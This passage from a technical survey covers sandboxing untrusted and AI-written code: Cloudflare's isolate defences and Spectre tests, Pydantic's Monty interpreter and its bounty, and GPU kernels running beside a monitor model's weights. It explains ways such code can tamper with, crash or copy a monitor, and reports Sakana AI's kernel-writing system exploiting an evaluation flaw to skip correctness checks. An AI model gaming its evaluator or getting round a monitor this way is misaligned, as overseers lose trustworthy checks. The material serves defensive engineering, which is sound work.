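The resulting address is always less than 4 GiB above the base, whatever value an attacker writes into the offset. LFI's guards calculate addresses the same way. V8 has offered these offsets since 2020 to save memory, and the sandbox builds on them. JavaScript objects occupy the first 4 GiB. Another 4 GiB holds input and output buffers, which V8 locates with 33-bit offsets, so the sandbox spans 8 GiB of addresses.

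At first, all isolates in a process had to share one sandbox, so thousands of customers' programs would have had to fit their heaps into 4 GiB. Igalia, a software company, changed V8 for Cloudflare so that one process could contain many sandboxes, and Cloudflare now gives each isolate its own.

### Random and rotating protection keys

Corry and Gupta count up to 15 available keys on a current x86 processor. V8 uses a few of them to protect the machine code it generates, which leaves about 12 for separating isolates. Cloudflare assigns one of these to each isolate's heap. If a program tries to read a heap that has a different key, the processor blocks the read, and Cloudflare stops the program and investigates.

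When keys are assigned at random, a stray read into another isolate has a one-in-twelve chance of finding a matching key, so the keys stop about 92% of such reads. This helps detect attacks, since most attempts trigger an alarm, but in a process with 1,200 isolates, about 100 would share the attacker's key and remain exposed.

Assigning the keys in a fixed order works better because the V8 sandbox limits how far most bugs can reach. Corry and Gupta assume that an attacker can change any data inside the sandbox but can't run arbitrary machine code. The 32-bit offsets then keep ordinary references inside. Arrays are the exception, because V8 finds an element by multiplying its index by the size of an element. If the attacker has changed an array's recorded length, V8 may accept an index that is far too large. With a 32-bit index and elements of eight bytes, the access can go this far:

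2³² × 8 bytes = 2³⁵ bytes = 32 GiB

V8 normally protects against this by leaving 32 GiB of addresses unused around each sandbox, but Cloudflare doesn't have enough room for that. A Linux program usually has 128 TiB of addresses, enough for 16,384 adjacent sandboxes of 8 GiB, but for only about 3,270 with 32 GiB gaps between them. Cloudflare therefore packs the sandboxes tightly and gives them the twelve keys in rotation. If the first sandbox starts at address 0, the next one with the same key is the thirteenth, which starts at 12 × 8 = 96 GiB. The faulty access can reach 32 GiB past the end of the first sandbox, to the 40 GiB mark. That range covers four neighbours on each side, and none of them has the same key as the first sandbox.

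| | Random keys | Rotating keys |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one of the eight sandboxes in reach has the attacker's key | about 50% | 0 |
| Chance that an isolate chosen from the whole process has the attacker's key | about 8% | about 8% |

By the same calculation, five keys in rotation would be just enough. Rotation depends on the V8 sandbox, because a bug that lets the attacker choose any address in the process still exposes about one isolate in twelve (second row).

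Corry and Gupta also say that an attacker who can run arbitrary machine code could switch off the keys in either scheme. ERIM inspects code to prevent this. Cloudflare instead accepts only JavaScript and WebAssembly, so an attacker first needs a bug that gives control over what the processor executes. The keys are a strong obstacle early in an attack on V8, when the attacker can only read or corrupt data, but they offer no protection once the attacker has taken over the engine.

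### The sandbox around the process

Another layer limits what an attacker who has taken over the engine can do outside the process. Cloudflare uses Linux namespaces, which restrict what a process can see of the machine, and seccomp, which filters system calls. Containers use these features too, but a container has to read its program from disk after the restrictions begin. The Workers runtime has already loaded by then, so Cloudflare can give it an empty file system and block every system call that concerns files.

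The process also has no direct access to the network. It communicates only with other processes on the same machine:

- An incoming proxy decrypts web traffic and passes requests on, so the keys for this encryption never enter the shared process.
- An outgoing proxy refuses requests to internal services and labels each remaining request with the Worker that made it.
- A supervisor process supplies customers' code and settings. The runtime can ask for a program only if it has received that program's encryption key with a request, so it can't list or load the others.

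This layer protects the server and the customers whose programs run in other processes. It doesn't protect programs in the same process as the attacker, because the attacker now controls the memory that holds their secrets. The cordons limit which customers are exposed in this way.

### Why speculative execution threatens a shared address space

The isolate, the V8 sandbox and the process sandbox all restrict what a program's instructions can do once the processor completes them. But a processor also starts instructions that it never completes. When it reaches a branch, such as a check that an index lies within an array, the data that decides the outcome may not have arrived yet. To save time, the processor predicts the outcome from earlier runs and continues along the likely path. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results and takes the other path.

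Data that the processor read on the wrong path may stay in its cache, a small, fast memory, which makes later access to that data faster. Code that can measure such timing differences can work out data it isn't allowed to read. This class of attacks is called Spectre.

A shared address space makes the problem worse for two reasons. The checks that keep a script inside its own heap are often ordinary branches, which the processor can mispredict and speculatively run past. The page table doesn't stop the resulting read, because it lets the process read every isolate's memory. If the secret were in another process, the attacker's page table would normally have no entry for it. Google's V8 developers have stated that V8 can't defend against Spectre, which is why Chrome runs different websites in separate processes.

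Cloudflare instead tries to keep programs from measuring time precisely. The time a Worker can read doesn't change while its code runs and advances only when the program sends or receives something, so a loop of a million steps appears to take no time. Workers also can't use several threads or share memory with each other, because a program could build a clock from these features. Browsers can't easily remove these features because existing websites need them. Refusing machine code also helps, because some processor instructions read a precise timer or empty the cache.

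A program that communicates over the network can still roughly estimate the time from outside, so these measures slow leaks but don't prevent them. Cloudflare aimed to make leaks too slow to be useful. It can also restart the runtime every day, which moves everything in memory and forces an attacker to start the search again.

### Moving suspicious programs to their own process

In *Dynamic Process Isolation*, Schwarzl, Borrello and colleagues (2021) tested these defences with Cloudflare's cooperation and still leaked 120 bits an hour. They did not consider this an immediate threat, but warned that such attacks tend to become faster with more engineering.

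They responded by separating only the programs that behaved suspiciously. Processors count events such as wrong guesses, and a Spectre attack causes unusual numbers of them. When a program's counts looked suspicious, the runtime moved it to its own process, where it kept working with somewhat more overhead. Stopping the program would have been simpler, but some legitimate programs also produce unusual counts, and their owners would have lost service.

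In Cloudflare's production environment, the detector wrongly flagged 0.61% of programs, and the monitoring added 2% overhead. If it had flagged every program, the overhead would have been that of ordinary process isolation plus the 2% for monitoring. Schwarzl and colleagues concluded that the method gave statistically the same security as a separate process for every customer, but this conclusion depended on the detector recognising attacks before they had leaked much.

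### Cloudflare's second test

Cloudflare tested its production service again in 2024 and early 2025, and published the research in 2026. Schwarzl and Pedersen report in *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers* that a test program read up to 12 bits a second from another Worker in the same process, with 99% accuracy. The target was an access token the researchers had placed in their own Worker, and they did not read any customer's data. They found no sign that anyone had exploited the weakness in the previous three years.

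| | 2021 test | Test published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | 120 bits an hour | up to 12 bits a second |
| Time to read a 32-byte key | about 2 hours | about 21 seconds |
| Time to copy a model with seven billion parameters of two bytes each | about 106,000 years | nearly 300 years |

This 360-fold increase makes the leak a practical danger to keys and tokens, though still not to model weights. The highest rate required favourable conditions. Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran the measurements in *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* at night, when the machine used 10 to 25% of its processor capacity. The leak was slower on busier machines but did not stop. At 99% accuracy, a single reading of a 32-byte key would contain two or three wrong bits.

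The result supersedes a statement in Cloudflare's documentation that its tests had produced no remote timing attack that worked in production, and it refutes the 2021 claim that detection was as good as separate processes. The detector failed for two reasons. First, it moved a program only after the current run ended, and some kinds of Worker can legitimately run for hours. Second, it measured suspicious events relative to a program's other activity, so an attack could look like an ordinary program with heavy network traffic.

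Cloudflare has since changed the detector to account for long runs and heavy traffic. Schwarzl and colleagues still regard both weaknesses as limits of the approach, not just oversights, because an attacker controls much of the behaviour that a detector measures. They recommend monitoring each program as it runs and using measurements that network traffic doesn't distort.

The other two repairs were the V8 sandbox, which Workers did not yet use at the time of the research, and the protection keys, which Cloudflare deployed in September 2025. The sandbox removes the full 64-bit pointers the test depended on, and a local experiment confirmed that the technique no longer works with the sandbox on. The keys block reads from a heap with a different key, including reads the processor makes on a wrong guess. The 92% figure for random keys comes from the arithmetic above, not from a repeated attack.

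Cloudflare does not call either defence complete. Some V8 objects still contain full pointers, and other forms of Spectre may not need them. There are only a few keys, and they protect an isolate only if the runtime sets each thread's access rights correctly. Schwarzl and colleagues still conclude that hardware protection such as the keys is the most effective defence for a shared process. Their results at least show that frozen clocks and detection were not enough.

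An operator can also reduce what a leak would expose by keeping the most valuable secrets in another process. Schwarzl and colleagues discuss LeakLess, which keeps secrets in a separate module, on the same machine or another one, and inserts them into requests as they leave. A token that a Dynamic Worker's parent adds to requests would then never be in the shared process. But developers have to mark each secret by hand, and the method doesn't suit programs that need to use the secret directly, for example to sign a document.

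### Monocle: generated code that cannot read outside its heap

The protection keys make the processor block a read after a wrong guess. Oldani, Blair and colleagues (2025), in *Monocle*, instead change the machine code so that a wrong guess can't cause an access outside the script's heap. They built Monocle into GraalVM, Oracle's runtime for JavaScript, Python and Ruby. GraalVM interprets a script at first and compiles the parts that run often. Monocle applies only to the compiled parts, because they give an attacker the most influence over what the processor executes.

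GraalVM locates objects by their offset from the start of the heap, much as V8 does. Before each read from the heap, Monocle adds a mask that clears any bits that would take the offset too far:

address = base + (offset AND mask)

The mask is a form of software fault isolation, but here the language already keeps a correct script inside its heap. The mask enforces the same limit when the processor mispredicts. As with LFI's guards, a misprediction can't skip the mask. Writes need no mask, because a store on a mispredicted path doesn't reveal data to the attacker.

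Some reads have to go outside the heap, and sometimes the compiler can't determine where a read will go. A mask would send those reads to the wrong address, so Monocle puts a barrier before them, an instruction that makes the processor wait until its earlier predictions are resolved. Barriers are much slower than masks, but few reads need them. In a test with a standard collection of JavaScript programs, compiled functions averaged 1,435 instructions, 98 of them relevant to security. Monocle protected 62% of these with masks and 5% with barriers. The remaining 33% belonged to a pattern that protects jumps whose targets the processor has to predict.

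A verifier examines the finished machine code before the runtime uses it. Every read from a calculated address must have a mask or a barrier, or the verifier must show that an attacker couldn't use it to leak data. If a function fails the check, the runtime keeps interpreting it, so a missing mask makes the script slower instead of exposing a secret. Ordinary tests rarely find such mistakes, because the program still gives correct results without the mask. The check takes 0.25 milliseconds per function on average, while compilation takes 41 milliseconds for the quick first version and 402 for the optimised one.

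Monocle slowed the benchmark programs by about 20% on average. GraalVM's existing protection with the same breadth, a barrier at every branch target, is far slower. Programs ran 3.2 times as fast with Monocle as with those barriers in the Ruby tests, and 7.3 times as fast in one of the JavaScript collections. Monocle was also faster than GraalVM's lighter settings, which omit some barriers. Compared with the lightest setting, it was only 9 to 15% faster in three of the six collections.

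For a service like Workers, 20% more processor time would be a large increase, but much less than the tenfold increase Cloudflare expects from separate processes. Oldani and colleagues believe their method would also work in V8, which uses similar offsets, but they have not built that version. Unlike the keys, masks don't limit the number of isolates.

Monocle trusts more software than LFI. LFI's verifier accepts code from any compiler, while Monocle's assumes that the compiler sends every indirect jump to a permitted place. Monocle also assumes that the interpreter and the rest of the trusted program contain no code that an attacker could use for a leak. A monitor that accepts calls from AI-written scripts is part of that trusted program, so its developers would have to search it for such code separately. Monocle does not cover Meltdown, a related class of attacks that exploit faults in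 how particular processors enforce access rights, and relies on the manufacturers to fix those faults.

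## Monty: an interpreter for AI-written Python

V8 keeps each customer's JavaScript in its own heap, but CPython, the standard Python interpreter, has no comparable boundary between a monitor and the code it checks. Monty is an interpreter for a subset of Python. Pydantic, a company known for its data-validation library, wrote it in Rust to run short AI-written programs that call a few trusted functions. Pydantic introduced Monty in February 2026 as an interpreter that runs inside the agent's own process. Monty's Python package now always runs the interpreter in separate worker processes, because hostile input can still crash it.

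### Why standard Python offers no boundary

Python's built-in function `exec` runs text as code in the same interpreter as the program that calls it. According to Pydantic's *Agent Sandboxes*, code that runs this way can do anything the application can.

Untrusted code may still be able to tamper with the monitor after the dangerous functions are removed, because Python programs can inspect their own objects. An object refers to its class, a class refers to related classes, and a function refers to the variables of the module that defined it. Code that receives one harmless object may be able to follow these references to the monitor's functions and policy and replace them. It may also reach a compiled library, which can access any address in the process.

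A host program can observe such actions by installing audit hooks, functions that the Python interpreter calls before sensitive operations such as opening a file. A hook can stop the operation by raising an error. But PEP 578, the proposal that introduced the hooks, presents them as a way to make actions visible, not as a sandbox. They are useful for logging, but the Python documentation warns that malicious code can disable or bypass hooks written in Python.

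Hermetic's *Threat Model* similarly states that Hermetic, an in-process guard for ordinary Python code, is not a security boundary. It recommends Hermetic for catching tests, plugins or language models that misbehave without malice, for example when a library unexpectedly downloads a file.

Hugging Face went further in smolagents, its library for agents that write Python. The library's local executor goes through the code's syntax tree and carries out each operation itself instead of using `exec`. It allows only listed imports and limits how many operations the code can run. Hugging Face still warns that no local Python sandbox can be completely secure, and recommends a separate sandbox for untrusted code. The executor is itself a Python program that works with CPython's objects, so a missing rule can let the code reach CPython's internals. The code can also do harm through the ordinary functions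 of a permitted package.

Running CPython inside another language's runtime doesn't isolate untrusted code if the connection between the two runtimes stays open. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25905* (2026) describes this flaw in mcp-run-python, a tool based on Pyodide, which is CPython compiled to WebAssembly. The host has to close that connection or confine both runtimes together.

### From source text to a paused call

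Monty shares no code with CPython. Pydantic describes a run that has these steps:

1. The host gives Monty the code as text, together with input values and the functions the code may call.
2. Monty parses the text with the parser from Ruff, an existing tool that checks Python code.
3. If the host requests it, a type checker compares the code with descriptions of the available functions. It can report, for example, that the code passes text where a function expects a number.
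4. Monty compiles the code to its own bytecode, a compact list of instructions, and carries them out.
5. When the code calls one of the host's functions, Monty pauses and gives the host the function's name and arguments.
6. The host runs the function, and Monty continues with the result.

CPython uses bytecode too, but Monty has no instruction for opening a file, contacting a server, reading an environment variable or starting another program, and it can't call compiled libraries. Pydantic's *Security Model* names two exceptions, the system clock and the operating system's random number source. The host can freeze the clock or supply a fixed starting value for the random numbers. Freezing the clock makes timing leaks harder to measure, though Cloudflare's tests showed that this alone doesn't stop them.

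Suppose a user wants the temperature in Paris in degrees Fahrenheit, and the host offers one function that finds a place's coordinates and another that returns the temperature there in Celsius. A model could write this program:

```python
place = get_lat_lng('Paris')
celsius = get_temp(place['lat'], place['lng'])
f'{celsius * 9 / 5 + 32:.0f} °F'
```

With invented values, the exchange looks like this:

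| Stage | What the host receives | What the host returns |
|---|---|---|
| First pause | `get_lat_lng` with `'Paris'` | `{'lat': 48.9, 'lng': 2.4}` |
| Second pause | `get_temp` with `48.9` and `2.4` | `20` |
| End of the program | `'68 °F'` | – |

The host can check each call against its policy during the pause, before it runs the function. It has the function names and arguments that Kairos lacks, so it can, for example, compare an email's recipient with a list of permitted addresses. But the call doesn't include where an argument came from, so an address that the code copied from a hostile web page looks the same as one the user supplied.

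Some arguments also change form on the way to the host. Pydantic's *Worker execution (monty subprocess, monty-pool, Monty/AsyncMonty)* explains that if the code passes a function, the host receives a text description of it. The host can't distinguish this from an ordinary string with the same content, so a check has to examine the value and not assume that it came from a real function.

The host can delay answering a call by saving the paused program as a snapshot, a sequence of bytes, and continuing it later, even in another process. This lets a monitor hold a risky call for hours until a person approves it. Pydantic reported at launch that a snapshot takes only a few kilobytes.

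Snapshots need protection in storage because Monty doesn't check who produced them. A snapshot contains the program's resource limits and can lead to requests to call host functions, so an attacker who alters the snapshot may change the limits and the requests. Pydantic tells developers to keep snapshots in trusted storage or verify a cryptographic signature before loading them.

### What the host gives away

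Each host function runs with the full authority of the agent's process. Pydantic guarantees that the code can reach only what the host provides, but can't guarantee that those things are safe. A function that fetches any web address gives the code the network access that Monty withholds. The function must check its arguments to avoid becoming a confused deputy.

The host can also offer an object and list the attributes and methods the code may use. In one of Pydantic's examples, the code may read a bank account's owner and balance and call its method for withdrawing money, but not its method for closing the account. The list doesn't limit the amount withdrawn, and the example's method subtracts whatever number it receives. A real method would have to reject negative amounts and withdrawals larger than the balance.

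The host can give the code access to a directory under a virtual path such as `/data`. It opens the directory once and carries out every operation relative to it, so neither `..` in a path nor a symbolic link can lead outside the directory. The host chooses whether the code may only read the files or also change them. It can also keep changes in memory and discard them after the run.

Mistakes in this trusted part can undermine a sound interpreter. In April 2026, Pydantic set up a public server and offered a reward to anyone who could read a secret from it. Pydantic's founder, Colvin (2026), reports in *Hack Monty* that separate requests accidentally shared a simulated file system because he had misused a helper he wrote himself. He blamed the helper's poor interface. One participant wrote a file at the secret's path, and others read it and thought they had found the secret. No secret leaked,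 and Pydantic corrected the server.

Monty also can't install third-party packages, so it can't directly run programs that import NumPy or pandas. Such programs made up a large part of the scripts that Sivaraman and colleagues collected. In *Running Pydantic’s Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly*, Willison (2026) tried the first release, which didn't support class declarations. Willison thought this hardly mattered, because a model can read the error message and rewrite its code. Monty has since gained classes and more of the standard library.

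A host can call such packages on the code's behalf. Pydantic did this with Beautiful Soup, which extracts data from web pages, and Playwright, which controls a browser. These packages run outside the sandbox with arguments that the untrusted code chose, so a flaw in one of them could expose the host even if Monty works correctly.

### Rust's exceptions and the public attacks

Confinement also depends on the interpreter's own code being correct. Monty contains a few unsafe sections, which switch off some of Rust's checks against memory errors. It also has to create and free the Python program's objects, and a mistake there can be exploitable. Pydantic lists this memory management and the boundary around shared directories as the two areas needing the most careful review.

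The public test in April exposed such a mistake. The server held one secret in a file and another in an environment variable, and Monty was its only sandbox. According to Pydantic, the server received about 1.5 million requests from roughly 650 internet addresses. In less than 48 hours, Owen Kwan of the security company Veria Labs ran code outside the interpreter and read the environment variable, earning him the full $5,000.

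The flaw was a use-after-free, in which the program kept using memory it had already released. Monty's garbage collector is meant to free only objects the program no longer needs, but it also freed some that an unsafe section still relied on. Version 0.0.16 makes the collector keep every such object. Pydantic also reviewed the other unsafe sections again.

A second round, with a $10,000 reward, began at the end of May. In August, Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results* reported that nobody had escaped or read a secret, though participants had found crashes and problems with resource limits. This is encouraging, but as Anderson argued, a failed attack doesn't show that a system is secure. The first round also showed that one mistake in an unsafe section can expose a lot.

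Code can cause harm without escaping, for example by running forever or using all the machine's memory, so Monty limits running time and memory use. If a program tries to build a string of a trillion characters, Monty blocks the attempt before allocating the memory. In May, Willison (2026) had an AI coding agent examine a recent release, and the limits on time, memory and nested calls appeared to work as advertised.

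These limits leave some gaps that the host must cover:

- Monty's clock stops while a host function runs, so a program that repeatedly calls slow functions can last much longer than its time limit. The host can cap the number of pauses.
- Monty checks the time only at certain points in a run. The host needs its own deadline, after which it ends the process.
- A time limit restarts with each new piece of code in the same session, so the host has to limit the session's total use.
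- Monty makes no promises about the state of its memory after a time or memory limit stops the code. The host should discard the session.

### The move to worker processes

At launch, Pydantic promoted Monty as an interpreter that developers could embed in an agent, without a container or another service. Tests with random input had already caused stack overflows and other failures, according to Talk Python's *Monty* (2026), which is based on a February interview with Colvin. A stack overflow occurs when nested operations use up the memory reserved for them. If the code and the agent share a process, an overflow can end both.

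An escape was a greater danger. Prefect, a software company that uses Monty in its product and helped fund the second reward, warned that with an embedded interpreter "a sandbox escape is a host compromise".

Pydantic changed the design between May and August 2026. In its August announcement, it gave these reasons for running Monty in a separate process:

- A failure while Monty parses, type-checks or runs code ends only the worker.
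- A custom memory allocator can measure and limit the worker's memory accurately.
- The host can end the worker if Monty's own time check fails.
- One application can run many workers in parallel.

The Python package no longer offers an in-process option. In the description of version 1.7.0, released on 24 November, Pydantic (2026) says that Monty can never be completely crash-proof against memory failures caused by hostile input. If a worker crashes, the package reports an error and replaces the worker.

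The other packages differ in how they run the interpreter:

| Package | Where the code runs | What a crash can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Python and native JavaScript | Worker process | The worker |
| WebAssembly version for JavaScript | Separate thread | Usually the worker, but sometimes the whole process |
| Rust package `monty-pool` | Worker process | The worker |
| Rust package `monty` | The calling process | The whole application |

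The core Rust package therefore keeps the original design. It runs AI-written code "inside your own process", according to Pydantic's *monty 0.0.21*, and the current security documentation confirms this. Pydantic recommends `monty-pool` instead.

The new boundary also protects secrets. A local worker starts with an empty environment (apart from one necessary setting on Windows), so it doesn't inherit the agent's credentials. The attack that won the first round would not have found the secret variable there. Functions that need a key run in the agent's process, and the worker receives only their results.

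The agent's process treats every message from a worker as untrusted. It limits how much memory a message can use and discards any worker that breaks the protocol. Once the process has read a message, the worker can't change an argument between the check and its use. Jenny and Secpoline prevent such changes by copying arguments into protected memory.

Running the worker as a separate process does not by itself restrict its system calls, and Monty adds no seccomp filter, container or virtual machine. An attacker who escapes the interpreter therefore has whatever rights the operating system gives the worker, which may include access to the user's files and the network. An operator can confine the worker further or run it on another machine.

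Each worker also serves up to 1,000 sessions by default, one after another, so a compromised worker could observe later sessions. Pydantic recommends a new worker for each session when users don't trust each other.

### Start-up times

Monty's main attraction is that it starts quickly. Pydantic's *Monty* compares it with other sandboxes. The figures are Pydantic's own.

| Sandbox | New sandbox, ms | Ten commands, ms |
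|---|---|---|
| Monty, local worker | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Monty, remote server | 1.70 | 4.90 |
| CPython in WebAssembly (Wasmtime) | 16 | 180 |
| Docker container, local | 195 | 700 |
| Commercial sandbox service | 1,500 | 400 |
| Pyodide in the Deno JavaScript runtime | 2,700 | 35 |

The comparison favours Monty in two ways. Monty takes its sandbox from a pool that the application has already created, while the others have to create theirs. Monty also keeps its state between commands, while the others rerun all earlier commands with each new one, so they run 55 commands instead of ten. An operator who kept a container ready with an open Python session would see a smaller difference.

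Monty starts more slowly now that it runs in a separate process. When Pydantic released Monty, it reported that a small program took 4.5 microseconds inside the agent's process, or 4.8 milliseconds with type checking. A new sandbox in a worker process now takes 0.80 milliseconds, nearly 180 times the 4.5-microsecond figure, although the two tests ran different programs.

Each command in a local worker takes about 0.04 milliseconds, including the messages in both directions. On a 2.6 GHz processor, that is about 100,000 cycles, compared with 69 for a protected call in ERIM. As with Kairos, the delay hardly matters for an agent that waits seconds for the model. In Pydantic's test with a weather agent, the task took 9.1 seconds with Monty and 12.2 seconds with ordinary tool calls, mainly because the agent using Monty queried the model twice instead of four times.

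## AI-written GPU kernels beside a monitor's model weights

Some monitors, such as Kairos, use a language model to judge doubtful actions, so they have to protect the model's weights from changes and copying. Protection keys can guard weights in ordinary memory with almost no overhead, but they have no effect on a graphics processor (GPU), where larger models usually run.

### Sixteen gigabytes under one key

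A model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 16 gigabytes. That is about 3.9 million pages of 4 KiB, or about 7,600 pages of 2 MiB. One protection key is enough for all of them, because a domain can contain any number of pages.

The monitor assigns the key when it loads the model. Linux then has to update the page-table entry for every page of the weights, so larger pages make this step much faster. Reassigning the key would repeat these updates, so the weights should keep their key permanently and not share it with other domains through a library such as libmpk.

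PKRU's read-only setting is enough if reading the weights wouldn't help an attacker, for instance because the operator downloaded a public model. A privately trained model needs the stricter setting, which also blocks reads. An attacker with a copy of the model could test actions against it until one passed, and the operator wouldn't see the failed attempts. The monitor should also apply fixed rules, even if the weights are secret, because an attacker may guess which public model the operator started from.

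The monitor's instructions to the model, its intermediate results and its final answer belong in protected memory along with the weights, because untrusted code could change the verdict by altering any of them.

Opening the domain once per inference adds almost nothing to the running time. A typical model of this kind reads all its weights to produce each word or part of a word. Reading 16 gigabytes at an assumed 100 gigabytes a second takes 0.16 seconds, or about 416 million cycles at 2.6 GHz. ERIM's switch takes 69 cycles, about one six-millionth of that. If 16 threads share the calculation, each must open the domain separately, which takes about 1,100 cycles in total.

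This is an estimate, because ERIM's published tests didn't include model weights. Memory protection keys don't protect the file that contains the weights. If untrusted code can change that file, it can replace the model before the monitor next loads it, so the operator should make the file read-only and check its cryptographic hash.

### Contexts on the GPU

A GPU kernel is a function that thousands of GPU threads can run at once. It is unrelated to the operating system's kernel. Language models can write GPU kernels to speed up neural networks, but the results need independent checks. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), Sakana AI admitted that its kernel-writing system had sometimes used a memory flaw in the evaluation code to avoid correctness checks.

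Programs use NVIDIA's GPUs through a platform called CUDA. Each program works in a context, which NVIDIA's *The CUDA Driver API* compares to a process on a CPU. A context contains the program's GPU memory and loaded code, and has its own address space. According to *Guardian* (Pavlidakis, Vasiliadis and colleagues, 2024), it also has its own page table, so code in one context can't access another's memory.

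There is no such boundary inside a context. A program loads GPU code as modules, which resemble shared libraries, and modules from different authors can run in the same context under the same page table. If a monitor loads an AI-written kernel into the context that holds the monitor's weights, the kernel can read or change them. This can also happen by accident, because CUDA doesn't check whether a memory access stays within the intended block. *Chasing Elusive Memory Bugs in GPU Programs* (2026) attributes the missing check to performance.

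A process can keep untrusted kernels away from the weights by creating a second context for them. But a kernel usually comes with CPU code that prepares its data and launches it. NVIDIA's interface lets any CPU thread switch between the process's contexts, so this code could switch to the monitor's context and copy the weights. The second context is sufficient only if the monitor supplies the launching code itself.

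### Why CPU keys don't control the GPU

PKRU restricts only memory accesses made by instructions running on a CPU core. The GPU has its own memory management unit, which doesn't check PKRU, so once the monitor has copied its weights to the GPU, the protection key protects only the original copy in CPU memory.

On some machines, the GPU can also access the original copy. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) describes systems in which GPU code can directly access memory that a program allocated on the CPU. The two processors share one set of addresses, but the GPU still has no PKRU register.

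Linux makes the same distinction for other devices. When a device that shares a process's memory requests a missing page, the operating system handles the request outside the thread that owns the memory. *iommu/vt-d* (Pan, 2021) therefore marks such requests as exempt from protection keys. The patch concerns Intel's hardware for device memory access, so it is not direct evidence about NVIDIA's driver, but the same reasoning applies because PKRU describes the rights of a CPU thread, not those of a device.

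Untrusted CPU code can also use the GPU as a confused deputy by requesting memory copies through its driver. CUDA sends requests to the driver through `ioctl`, a general system call for controlling devices, and Cerberus's list of calls to check does not include it. An operator who relies on protection keys should therefore block the untrusted code's access to the GPU driver, or route its requests through a trusted program that checks each one.

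### Separate processes and hardware partitions

The simplest defence is to run the AI-written kernel in another process, with its own GPU context and no access to the monitor's CPU memory. By default, the GPU alternates between the two contexts, so neither program can use the parts of the GPU that the other leaves idle. This wasted capacity matters less if the monitor has to approve an action before the agent continues, because the two programs then seldom need the GPU at the same time.

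The extra context also uses memory. Pavlidakis and colleagues measured 734 megabytes for four contexts holding no data, or about 180 megabytes each. One context would use only about 1% of the 16 gigabytes in the example.

NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several processes use the GPU simultaneously. It keeps their memory separate, but a fault in one process can stop the others. When Pavlidakis and colleagues made one program access an illegal address, the MPS server and all the other programs also terminated. AI-written code could therefore shut down the monitor without reading its weights. The operator should refuse the agent's actions while the monitor is unavailable.

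This weakness appears fixable in software. *Characterization-Guided GPU Fault Resilience in NVIDIA MPS* (2026) adds fault isolation to MPS and reports that a neighbouring program survived all seven combinations of faults in one test. In another, a program serving a language model kept running after its neighbour failed, but crashed immediately without the added isolation.

Some high-end NVIDIA GPUs can also divide their hardware into partitions using Multi-Instance GPU (MIG). Each partition has its own share of the memory and computing units, and a fault in one doesn't stop the others. Partitions come in fixed sizes, so the operator may have to reserve more than the monitor needs. Changing a partition's size requires resetting the whole GPU, which takes hundreds of milliseconds according to the studies that Pavlidakis and colleagues cite. MIG doesn't prevent every indirect leak. Nazaraliyev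 and colleagues could infer what kind of workload another partition was running, though NVIDIA does not consider this a security issue.

| Arrangement | Can code reach the other program's GPU memory? | Can a fault stop the other program? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared context | Yes | Yes | None |
| Separate processes that take turns | No | No | Idle capacity, about 180 MB per context |
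| MPS | No | Yes, in the standard version | About 180 MB per context |
| MIG | No | No | Fixed partition sizes |

### Guards in GPU code

Pavlidakis and colleagues built Guardian, which lets programs share one context safely by applying software fault isolation to GPU code. Guardian gives each program its own partition of GPU memory and adds a guard before every load and store. The guards go into PTX, an intermediate form of GPU code that NVIDIA's driver compiles to machine code. Many closed-source libraries include a PTX version, so Guardian can add guards to them without their source code.

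As in address sandboxing on the CPU, the guard takes two instructions, here a bitwise AND with a mask and a bitwise OR with the partition's base address. The mask depends on the partition's size, which must be a power of two. Suppose an untrusted kernel has a 16-megabyte partition that starts at `0x7fa2d0000000`, and requests an address among the monitor's weights. The guard redirects the request to the kernel's own partition:

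| Step | Address |
|---|---|
| The kernel's request | `0x7fa2c0402010` |
| After AND with `0x000000ffffff` | `0x000000402010` |
| After OR with `0x7fa2d0000000` | `0x7fa2d0402010` |

A separate process, the manager, loads the modified kernels and is the only program with access to the GPU. It also checks requests to copy memory, which would otherwise bypass the guards. Guardian directs programs to the manager by replacing the CUDA libraries they load. Hostile machine code could bring its own copy of those libraries, so the operator should also block the untrusted process from opening the GPU's device files.

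Pavlidakis and colleagues compared the two-instruction guard with two alternatives that work for partitions of any size. One calculates a remainder to find the position in the partition. The other compares the address with both ends of the partition, so it detects an access outside the partition instead of redirecting it.

| Guard | Extra GPU cycles per access | Average running time compared with unprotected programs |
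|---|---|---|
| Two bitwise instructions | 8 | 9% longer |
| Remainder | 28 | 29% longer |
| Comparison with both ends | 80 | about 1.7 times as long |

The eight cycles are small compared with the 220 to 350 that a load from the GPU's main memory takes. They would add nearly 30% if all the data were in the fastest cache, which takes 28 cycles, but this was rare in the tested programs. In tests with three small image networks, the guards and copy checks together accounted for about 2.9 percentage points of the overhead, and the rest came from passing requests through the manager. Programs that ran simultaneously under Guardian were 4.84% slower than under MPS, but they finished sooner than programs that took turns on the GPU, by 23% on average according to the paper's results section and 37% according to its introduction.

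These measurements are weak evidence about a monitor based on a large language model. The tests used older and much smaller networks on GPUs with 12 and 16 gigabytes of memory, where the weights in the example would leave almost no room for anything else. The security analysis relies on reasoning about how the design blocks certain attacks, without tests on hostile kernels. Guardian also leaves some types of GPU memory unprotected and doesn't cover side channels or denial of service.

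Another gap is that nothing checks the final machine code. NVIDIA's driver compiles the PTX after Guardian adds the guards, so the driver's compiler is part of the trusted computing base, much as the compiler is in WebAssembly. An operator also can't accept kernels that arrive only as machine code, because Guardian has no PTX to modify.

*Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) instead uses static analysis to validate GPU code before it runs, with a reported overhead of about 2% on two language models, BERT and NanoGPT. Both are small by current standards, but they resemble a modern monitor more closely than Guardian's image networks do.

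None of these methods helps if the AI-written kernel performs part of the monitor's calculation. Such a kernel needs to read the weights, and it can change the verdict by returning wrong results. Guardian doesn't separate blocks of memory within one program either. The operator has to treat this kernel as part of the monitor and test it in a separate process, on a copy of the model, before using the kernel.

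### Separating a kernel from the program that tests it

The evaluator that tests an AI-written kernel is a kind of monitor. It runs the kernel, compares the output with a trusted reference implementation and measures the speed. The reference results and the timer need protection, because a kernel that can read the results or distort the timing can get a high score without doing the computation.

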